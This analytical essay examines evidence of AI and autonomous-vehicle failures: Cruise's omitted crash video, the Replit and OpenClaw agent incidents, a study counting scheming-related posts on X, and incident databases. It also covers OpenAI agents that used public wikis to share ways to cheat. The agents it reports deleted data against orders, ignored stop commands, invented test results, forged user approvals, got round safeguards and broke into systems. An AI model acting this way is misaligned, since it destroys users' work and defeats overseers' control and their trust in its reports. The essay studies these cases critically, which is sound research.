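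Greentheonly said Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he couldn't extract it from a car that crashed today. That may make the cars more secure, but it also leaves crash victims more dependent on Tesla.

### What Cruise left out

Tesla said it couldn't find the data in the Benavides case, whereas Cruise had the decisive video from the start. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

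Cruise legitimately wanted to correct the impression that its car had caused the accident, but the video it showed journalists ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had shown it a similarly shortened version. Cruise said it had played the whole video for the agency.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm concluded that employees had tried to play the full video for regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection. The employees had hoped the video would be clear without explanation, and hadn't mentioned the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and didn't find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

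The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise's crash report to NHTSA had also omitted the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. In a separate criminal case, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. Prosecutors deferred the charge under a three-year agreement that runs until November 2027 unless they end it early. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

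### User error and AI agents

When an AI agent causes damage, the company can blame the user for giving it too much access. In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the incident, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, which interrupted a cloud service for 13 hours. Amazon called it "user error, not AI error", because an engineer had broader permissions than expected.

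Both accounts could be true, since the permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment and Kiro chose to do so. Amazon could test its explanation by giving Kiro the same task and permissions many times in a copy of the system. If Kiro deleted the environment in 30 of 100 runs, and engineers with the same access almost never did, blaming only the permissions would be misleading.

Other companies have confirmed what their users posted. Replit's chief executive confirmed a customer's report that the company's agent had deleted the customer's database. In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor complained online about a rule that limited them to one device. A co-founder replied that there was no such rule and that Cursor's AI support agent had made it up.

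A screenshot can be enough when the company doesn't dispute what the AI wrote. Jake Moffatt had a screenshot of incorrect advice from an Air Canada chatbot that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that he could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this defence and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

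Terms of use can stop people from collecting evidence. In September 2024 OpenAI emailed some users who had asked its o1 model about its hidden reasoning, warning that they could lose access. One of them, Marco Figueroa, who managed a Mozilla programme that pays people to find flaws in AI models, said the warning hindered his safety research. OpenAI said it hid the reasoning partly for competitive advantage.

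Companies need rules against bypassing safeguards, because attackers and safety researchers use many of the same methods. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. The promise would protect researchers who follow agreed rules, but probably not an ordinary user who accidentally finds a failure and posts it.

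### How suppression biases what is left

Suppose testers see 1,000 failures and post clips of 100 of them, along with 200 clips of good drives. Failures then make up a third of the clips. If a non-disclosure agreement leads the testers to post only 40 of the failures and the same 200 good drives, that share falls to a sixth, even though the software hasn't changed.

Restrictions also affect who posts. Owners who fear a lawsuit may stay silent or post anonymously, and anonymous clips are harder to check. Committed critics with money for lawyers, such as O'Dowd, keep publishing. The remaining evidence looks more partisan, so companies can dismiss it more easily.

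Confidential settlements have a similar effect on court records. In September 2026, Tesla settled a case about a Model S on Autopilot that had hit a fire engine in California, killing the driver. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the terms are secret. Angulo and the Benavides family had turned down a confidential offer in their own case because they wanted the public to know about the missing data.

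If 20 families sue a carmaker and half of them would win at trial, the company can settle 8 of the 10 cases it would lose and take the other 12 to trial. It would then win 10 of those 12, and anyone who looked only at verdicts would think the company was usually in the right.

Companies can also bias the record with accurate data, by publishing logs only when they show that their software was not at fault. Tesla described the Katy data within days, but Zhang had to protest to get hers, and the Benavides family's lawyers had to hire a hacker to get theirs. A rule that gave drivers and victims the full log after every serious crash would remove this bias, and Tesla could still defend itself when the driver had floored the accelerator.

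## Agent failures that users post online

People who use AI agents often have a record of what the software did, whereas Zhang Yazhou had to protest to get hers. When an agent goes badly wrong, some of them post that record. Two of these posts became famous, and a London think tank now searches X for others like them.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the SaaStr community for software companies, was trying out Replit, whose AI agent builds apps from written instructions. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin posted screenshots on X in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked". It also told him that the data could not be restored.

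Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed within days that the agent had deleted the database and called the deletion unacceptable. His confirmation settled whether the deletion had happened, since a company has no reason to invent such an embarrassing failure. But Fortune reported at the time that Lemkin was able to restore the data, so the agent had been wrong about the consequences.

A genuine transcript is good evidence of what an agent wrote and did, but the agent's explanations are much weaker evidence of why it acted. A person who had deleted a database might say they "panicked", and a language model asked to explain itself will tend to produce a similar explanation.

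Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything. The separation is a good fix because it works even if the agent disobeys. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the attention the case received forced the update. One customer's posts were enough to prompt it, and nobody needed to know how often the agent deleted databases.

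### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. It began clearing out hundreds of emails and kept going after she told it several times to stop. She had to run to the computer to stop it, and then posted screenshots of the exchange.

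No company was running Yue's agent, so nobody could confirm the story as Masad had done. It rests mostly on her word, which is fairly good evidence in this case because she posted under her own name, she knows how these systems work, and the story made her look careless.

Yue attributed the failure to the size of her inbox. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software summarizes older text when space runs out. She said the summary had left out her instruction to wait. If she is right, the agent failed to wait because it no longer had the instruction, not because it disregarded it.

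This doesn't explain why the agent didn't stop when ordered to. The orders may have been waiting in a queue while the agent finished what it was doing, or the agent may have received them and carried on. A raw log with the time of each message could show which happened. The agent later acknowledged breaking Yue's instruction, but only after she reminded it of that instruction, so the acknowledgement doesn't help much to explain why it kept going.

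The agent then saved a new rule in its memory file about getting approval first. This rule is another written instruction, so it could fail as the first one did. Giving the agent permission to label emails but not delete them would be closer to what Replit did.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Researchers at the think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collected posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. They were looking for scheming, which they defined as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer didn't intend. Their count of incidents also includes behaviour that is only "scheming-related", which means that the agent either acted covertly or pursued an unintended goal. For example, they counted agents that openly disobeyed an order and agents that hid what they were doing.

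To be collected, a post had to mention AI, include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, and contain a word suggesting misbehaviour or shock. The researchers used more than 1,000 keywords, from "reward hacking" to "holy crap". They then narrowed the posts down in three steps:

| Step | What it removed | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Posts without the right words, or without an image or link | 3,391,950 posts |
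| Screening by a cheap AI model | Marketing, jokes, general talk about AI | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring by a stronger AI model | Anything below 5 out of 9 | 895 posts |
| Merging duplicates | Repeated reports of the same event | 698 incidents |

Screening removed about 95% of the posts, even though the researchers had told the model to keep anything borderline. The scoring model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its images, and only one in 205 scored high enough.

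### The nine-point score

A post scores 0 if it is irrelevant and 1 if the AI merely made a mistake. Unsupported claims score 2, and posts with some evidence but an ambiguous story score 3 or 4. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and a scheming-related explanation has to be more plausible than the ordinary ones. A post can still score 5 if the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor, or the source is a little doubtful.

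| Score | Strength of the evidence | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Moderate | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, but for behaviour of limited scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong enough to concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | Very strong, and more severe or strategic | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous and serious | 0 |

Of the 698 incidents, 74% barely met the threshold for inclusion. If the model had scored each one a point lower, only 182 would have qualified.

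The only 8 was from February 2026. An agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. This case is much better documented than most because the proposal and blog post were public, Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the owner later shared the agent's instructions. Those instructions didn't explicitly ask for anything like this. The owner could have left something out, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues investigated and thought malicious instructions were the less likely explanation.

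### Guards against fakes and ordinary mistakes

Most of the safeguards against bad reports are in the scoring model's instructions. The model has to give 0 to jokes, advertising, posts without a transcript, and cases where the user deliberately provoked the behaviour. If two scores seem to fit, it should choose the lower one, and if it is unclear whether the behaviour was scheming or an ordinary error, it should assume an error. The researchers also left out behaviour seen only in experiments.

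These rules are sensible, but they don't verify that a screenshot is real. The model receives a caption and a picture, and a carefully faked screenshot looks the same as a real one. The model also didn't always follow the rules. One of the study's examples is an email exchange with no transcript. The researchers thought it was authentic, but under the rules it should have scored 0.

The bigger difficulty is that agents also make ordinary mistakes. A coding agent told to clear a cache wiped an entire drive, including years of photographs. An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that several harms like these could be "better explained by capability limitations", such as misunderstanding an instruction.

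That seems inconsistent with the researchers' own definition of a 5, since an incident should score 4 or less if an ordinary explanation fits better. The harm, such as someone losing their photographs, was real either way. But a count of scheming-related incidents shouldn't include many cases that the researchers themselves might attribute to incompetence.

Agents' confessions make the problem worse. One agent admitted inventing the results of tests it had never run "to sound authoritative", and another said it had faked a repair "so you'd stop being angry". These confessions may be accurate, but models often agree with a user who accuses them of something, and Replit's agent was wrong even about whether the data was recoverable. The invented test results are evidence of fabrication, but the agent's stated motive is almost no evidence of why it invented them.

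Some incident reports also rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The researchers advise extra caution with these reports because the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

The individual cases are still valuable because they show that agents in ordinary use have exceeded their permissions, found another way to take an action that a safeguard had blocked, and claimed to have done work they hadn't. Researchers had previously seen most of this only in experiments, where critics could say that the set-up had encouraged it. The study found no cases of models deliberately failing a test or pretending to be aligned during training, but these would be hard to see outside a laboratory. It did find models that wrongly assumed a real user was testing them. None of the cases was catastrophic, and most of the damage was minor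 or easy to repair.

### Counting each event once

Of the 895 posts, 112, or one in eight, were about Yue's inbox. Counting each post as a separate failure would have made this one incident look like many.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged reports in three stages:

1. Software compared summaries of the posts, giving more weight to rare words, and grouped those with similar wording. This left 809 groups.
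2. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if the posts fell within 60 days and had at least slightly similar wording. This left 690.
3. A review of every group with three or more posts undid some bad merges and made one new one, for a total of 698.

The study describes the third stage as manual, but its software list includes Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for that stage. This stage correctly treated six posts about Claude deleting things as separate incidents, as each described a different user losing different data.

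The study seems to have got the Replit incidents wrong. Its review counted five posts as five incidents. By the study's own descriptions, two posts are about the same production database, two are about a later case in which Replit's agent wiped a codebase, and one is a round-up of failures by several agents, so there were two events. The database held over 1,200 executive records and was deleted during a code freeze, so it is surely Lemkin's, which the agent deleted three months before the study period began.

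Separate incidents may also have been counted as one. Eleven posts about Claude deleting a user's home directory, spread over 90 days, became a single incident. That may be right if one case went viral, but an agent could easily make the same mistake for several people. None of this would change the total of 698 very much, but it does mean that an "incident in December" may be a December post about something that happened in July.

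### The check on 52 posts

To see whether an AI model could do the scoring, two experts scored 52 posts with the same rubric. The researchers then had nine models score each post three times. They measured agreement with a quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference in scores) ÷ (average squared difference expected by chance)

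The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, where the maximum is 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 against the experts' consensus, the highest of the nine models, and was also the most consistent across runs.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe this as exceeding human agreement, but the comparison slightly favors the model. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, which has less random error than either score alone. A third expert might also have come closer to that average than the first two did to each other. The researchers also chose the best of nine models using the same 52 posts, so some of its lead may be luck.

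An agreement of 0.70 also allows more disagreement than it might seem to. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, they would typically differ by about 1.9 points, in a study where one point decides whether most incidents pass the cut-off. Kappa also isn't designed to test a cut-off. With the same spread, a model that scored every post exactly one point too high would get an excellent kappa of 0.93, even though it would turn every 4 into a 5.

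### How many incidents could be false alarms?

The 52 posts are also limited because the researchers picked them to include an example of each behaviour they had identified, along with some irrelevant posts. Nearly all posts in the real data are irrelevant, so even a tiny error rate matters.

If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to 0.1% of the posts that deserved less, about 183 of the 183,420 posts would be false reports, a fifth of the 895. The share could be higher among the final incidents, because merging duplicates turns many posts about a real viral event into one incident, while a misjudged post usually has no duplicates. If all 183 remained after merging, they would make up 26% of the 698 incidents.

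The test was too small to confirm an error rate as low as 0.1%. Even if all 52 posts had been irrelevant and the model had made no mistakes, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3/52, or about 6%. An error rate of 6% would mean over 10,000 false reports, far more than the model flagged in total. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 irrelevant posts with no mistakes.

We can't tell from the 52 posts whether the true error rate is 0.1%, or whether a fifth of the incidents are false. Having experts investigate a random sample of the 698 incidents would be cheaper, and we would learn more about the count from that than from any agreement score.

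### What the 4.9-fold rise rules out

The study's headline finding is that incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. One possible reason is that people were just talking more about AI misbehaving. To test this, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise with two others:

| | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
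| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Incidents rose from 0.2% of screened posts to 0.6%. That share would have stayed flat if X users had only posted more of the same, so the rise is good evidence against that explanation. A change of scorer can't explain the rise either, because the same model scored posts from every month.

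False alarms could explain the rise only if the error rate had gone up. At a constant rate of 0.1%, there would be 31 false alarms in the first month and 53 in the last. That leaves 34 and 266 real incidents, a nearly eightfold increase, which is steeper than the rise in the total count. The error rate could have gone up, because agents were becoming more common and an agent's clumsy file deletion looks more like disobedience than a chatbot's wrong answer does. If it had gone from 0.1% to 0.5%, real incidents would have risen only about 1.5-fold.

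The most obvious remaining explanation is growth in the use of agents. Screened posts include complaints about ordinary chatbots, so their number is a poor guide to how many people have given an AI access to their files. OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during the five months. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026. That figure doesn't measure growth, but it makes a several-fold increase in use over the winter plausible.

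Users may also have become better at documenting failures. A failure posted with a cropped screenshot in October might have scored 4, while the same failure posted with a full log in February would score 5 and be counted. Three-quarters of incidents scored exactly at the threshold, so a modest improvement in documentation could raise the count substantially.

If agent use tripled and each failure became 1.6 times as likely to be counted, those two changes would explain almost all of the rise.

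The study's statistical tests don't help to choose between them. They show that such a rise would be very unlikely if the daily rate had been constant (p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹²), but not why the number of posts went up. A regression put the growth in incidents at about 47% a month. After the researchers controlled for the volume of screened and negative posts, the coefficient they report works out at roughly 27% a month. General chatter therefore accounts for a good part of the growth but not all of it.

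Shaffer Shane and colleagues list more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies as possible causes, and acknowledge that their method can't separate them. The study doesn't show that chatbots are "getting worse at following instructions", the wording of one news headline collected in OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*.

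### The comparison with drug side effects

The researchers answer doubts about individual reports mainly by pointing out that drug regulators deal with the same problem. The UK's regulator can't confirm every side effect that patients report through its Yellow Card scheme, but analysing the reports together is still useful. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think their own data is good enough for spotting trends, suggesting hypotheses and noticing spikes worth investigating. They recommend combining it with experiments and companies' internal data.

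That is a reasonable defence of the method as an alarm, but Yellow Card reports have some advantages. They include the name of the medicine, and people don't gain followers by filing them. The regulator can contact the person who reported and find out roughly how many people take the drug. An X post may omit which model or settings the agent was using, and only the companies, if anyone, know the number of agent sessions.

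The researchers also argue that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, because many users never notice a failure and professionals often can't share logs from work. They are very likely right about failures as a whole, since the study covers one platform and only posts with an image or a link. But this doesn't address the false alarms, because a list can miss 99% of real incidents and still contain many that aren't real.

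They have also compared their proposal to how governments monitor disease outbreaks, Common Dreams reported. But epidemiologists also track how many people are getting tested, which helps them tell whether a rise in reported cases comes from more illness or more testing.

### The count since March

The prototype is now a permanent project called the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). In the 30 days to 7 August it recorded 338, or 11.3 a day, just above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. By comparison, the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, added 148 incidents from May to July, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

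The Observatory counted 306 incidents in July, or 9.9 a day, about the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. Reports of the July figure emphasized that it was a record and almost double June's. If the Observatory still counts the same way, incidents had fallen by about half by June and then returned to roughly their late-winter level. If the 47% monthly growth had continued, there would have been about 2,000 in July.

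The arguments against reading too much into the rise apply equally to the plateau. More people were presumably using agents by July, so the plateau could mean that agents had become better behaved. It could also mean that users no longer thought a deleted folder was worth posting about.

The jump from June to July may partly reflect users paying more attention to agent failures. Matias and Zhang write that people in AI policy became alarmed that summer after models in an OpenAI security evaluation compromised another AI company's systems. Users who had read about this would be more likely to see their own agent's mistakes as sinister and to post them.

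The Observatory's researchers cautioned that posts on X give only a partial picture, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). They also said that most incidents had caused no significant harm, but that a growing proportion showed more severe deception. However, the entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), includes an AI-generated assessment that calls the harms "direct and significant".

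In several of the summer cases, agents appeared to approve their own actions. They wrote a message that looked as if it came from the user, sometimes in the user's style, and then acted on it. This may be forgery, but it could also happen because the model failed to stop at the end of its own turn. A language model works by continuing text, so if it doesn't stop there, it naturally goes on to write what the user would probably say next. If the user has approved everything so far in the session, that is likely to be another approval.

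Researchers could use a raw log to prove that the user never sent the message, but not to explain why the model wrote it. They might learn why by repeating the session several hundred times and requiring approval in only half of the runs. If invented user messages were just as common in the runs where the agent had nothing to gain from them, the better explanation would be that the model failed to stop writing at the end of its turn. If they appeared mostly when the agent needed approval to finish its task, that would be much more worrying.

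## Incident databases and other records of agent failures

The Observatory finds agent failures by searching X. Other failures are known from news articles, developers' own safety reports and, more recently, reports that companies are legally required to make to a government. The organizations that collect these cases disagree about what counts as a failure and when two reports describe the same event, so an event can appear twice in one record and be missing from another.

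### What the AI Incident Database accepts

Anyone can submit a news article or other document to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether to include it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. The system doesn't have to be the only cause, but editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

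The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database clearly qualifies as an incident. A wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't, and neither do routine outages or most errors during testing. If an agent invents test results and the user notices in time, Shaffer Shane and colleagues could count it as an incident, but it probably wouldn't qualify for the AI Incident Database.

An event is a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, that is a near harm. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually isn't, because the safeguard worked. By the same logic, editors would probably not record an agent that asked to delete a folder and stopped when the user refused. That seems right for a database of harms, but it would be useful to know how often users have to refuse.

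Editors keep reports separate from incidents. A lawsuit or recall that follows a crash goes into the crash's existing record instead of becoming a new incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives totals of over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, so counting each report as an incident would make the incident total about four times as large.

Repeated failures are harder to count. Editors can record a similar failure of the same system as a "variant" of an earlier incident, or as a new incident if combining the two would hide something important. If an agent wiped ten people's home directories, the database could therefore list one incident with nine variants, or ten incidents.

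Editors prefer to base a new record on an official document, such as a court filing or a company's disclosure, or on independent reporting. User posts are their last choice, but they accept a firsthand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it. This preference makes the records more reliable, but it favours users like Lemkin and Summer Yue, who could easily attract a journalist's attention, over someone with 40 followers, who probably couldn't.

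The AI Incident Database's editors don't determine whether each allegation is true, and they word entries cautiously. For example, the title of *Incident 1604* states that OpenAI models "reportedly" compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI had itself disclosed the break-in, so "reportedly" doesn't imply serious doubt that it happened.

Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent prominent companies, as news-based records usually do, and to miss harms inside private organizations. Many agents work inside companies, where the public may never learn that an agent deleted a file. TIME reported that incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but attributed part of the rise to more media attention.

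### How the OECD's monitor turns news into incidents

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, leaves most of this work to language models. As of September 2025, OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* described these steps:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
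3. The models also label the individual articles. If they disagree with the event's label, the most common label among the articles wins.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the severity, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
5. Software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

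The OECD doesn't independently verify the news reports. It was still developing a way for people to submit cases directly, so a user's screenshots could be included only through a news article.

On 2 December 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 19,533 entries. The monitor defines an incident as an event that involves actual harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. Of the 17 entries at the top of the list, all dated the previous day, six were hazards. They included a forecast that AI could wipe out $500 trillion in asset values, a credit rating agency's stress test, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. None of these describes an AI system failing, so the total is not a count of AI failures.

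The monitor also doesn't reliably merge articles about the same event. It collects articles for four days, and the OECD writes that later ones are likely to be listed as a separate event. This is a problem for cases like the Katy crash, which returned to the news weeks later when federal investigators published their preliminary report.

The monitor also combines largely unrelated events. One of the 17 entries covers both a British test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, and real breaches of Canadian government systems. The Canadian breaches also appear to have their own entry, which would mean the monitor counted them twice on the same day.

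The OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This share is a better measure than the raw count, but it doesn't adjust for exposure. If AI news doubled because of interest in company share prices while incidents rose by half, the share would fall by a quarter.

### MIT's test of automatic labels

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the AI Incident Database's cases by severity, cause and type of risk. *TIME* and the 2026 World Disasters Report have used its results. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well such labels match experts' judgement.

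Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read reports of 10 incidents and independently labelled them under five classification schemes. They then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus. Eight language models each labelled the same incidents three times.

The reviewers often disagreed before their discussion. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. By comparison, the two experts who scored posts from X reached 0.70. The severity figure may overstate the reviewers' disagreement. They rated ten kinds of harm for every incident, and if most ratings were "none", kappa could be low even though they usually agreed.

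Several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement with each other on severity, cause and broad type of risk, although the reviewers agreed little on severity. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict.

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to study the models' mistakes on the EU risk level and suggest clearer instructions. With the new instructions, Opus matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five schemes. But the researchers tested the instructions on the same 10 incidents that had produced the mistakes, so the result is probably too optimistic. The sample is also so small that a model that labelled 8 of 10 incidents correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from 44% to 97%. The researchers plan a larger study and will set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check the tracker's performance.

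Even a fairly accurate model can create a false trend. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of severe incidents but also labels 10% of milder ones as severe:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents | 40 | 40 |
| Milder incidents | 360 | 760 |
| Severe incidents labelled severe | 32 | 32 |
| Milder incidents labelled severe | 36 | 76 |
| Total labelled severe | 68 | 108 |

The chart would show a 59% rise in severe incidents, although there were 40 in each year. More news coverage of minor failures could cause this false rise.

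Changing the model partway through would also distort a trend, so the researchers are right to plan to relabel the whole database. But charts made before the relabelling won't be comparable with those made after it. Relabelling would change some labels even with the same model, because Opus gave the same answer in repeated runs 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, 69%.

### METR's catalogue depends on what developers publish

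METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, keeps a catalogue specifically of agent incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously.

All 24 public cases come from documents that developers wrote. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of the cases happened during real use, but none comes from a user's post.

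The public cases of agent misbehavior include seven times as many involving Anthropic's agents as OpenAI's, and none involving other companies' agents. This is more likely because Anthropic publishes more detail than because its agents misbehave more often.

METR was also selective about its own cases. It found more than 100 solutions that it considered cheating but, after a quick review, included only those that seemed most interesting.

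In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its authority and was deceptive. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But a company can't publish an incident it never noticed, so a catalogue like this will mostly contain incidents that can be caught. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe ones.

METR says it adds cases as it finds them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still reported a total of 44 cases, although new ones had become public by then. METR also asked companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

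Government testers also publish cases. The UK's AI Security Institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions by agents during its cybersecurity tests, 15 of them by a Claude Mythos 5 agent. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, judged this report the most thorough of that summer's disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic had given different levels of detail about their own incidents, which makes those incidents hard to compare.

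### Agents' traces on the open web

In September 2026, outsiders revealed a case that OpenAI had known about for weeks but had not disclosed. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents used the site as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks.

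A group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the edits in late August while searching the web for unauthorized agent activity. The activity had begun in May, and the site's moderator had been deleting pages since June, but the problem hadn't reached the press or any public record of AI failures.

The researchers had several reasons to suspect OpenAI. About half of the usernames suggested a connection to the company, server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. The usernames and the cloud service are weak evidence, since anyone can choose a name and many companies rent Microsoft's servers. The visits are more suggestive. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German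 wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face break-in. But the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) records both in one entry, so anyone counting entries would count them as one incident.

Other investigators searched for the same usernames and pieces of text elsewhere. Within days, Reuters had reviewed findings from six individuals or groups. Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that everyone they spoke to had found more than 10 further sites. One researcher counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008.

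Reuters couldn't verify every site. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. However, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported that most finds were only a handful of posts and nobody had yet linked most of the new sites to a company.

Capture-recapture would probably underestimate the number of undiscovered sites, because many of the investigators started with the same text from the German wiki.

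Edits from before 4 September are much more convincing evidence than later ones, because once the story was public, anyone could copy the agents' phrases onto another site as a hoax. A wiki's edit history usually shows the date of each edit.

OpenAI was running the agents itself, so users couldn't have posted screenshots of these failures, and the people affected were bystanders. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said that OpenAI hadn't contacted him and that DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. Satter and Seetharaman described the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking, so the direct harm was probably small. It is more worrying that so much activity on public pages went unreported for months.

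According to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*, OpenAI promised its own framework for disclosing such behaviour and said that the industry lacked clear standards for doing so.

### What the law requires companies to report

The EU and California already require some reports, but mostly for much more serious harm.

| Rule | Start date | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 | "Without undue delay" |
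| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | 15 days in most cases, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report these incidents to the AI Office. Reporting one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

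Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice accept more specific reporting deadlines, including five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the code, and the European Commission said the company had filed an incident report about the German wiki. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to fulfil.

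No specific deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without causing measurable harm, as in the wiki case. These duties begin when a model goes on the market, so they may not cover models that a company hasn't released. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased research model.

A separate article of the Act covers reports on high-risk systems, such as AI for screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one aim of these reports is to help authorities spot harmful patterns early. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka. Companies are unlikely to file many of these reports before the rules apply.

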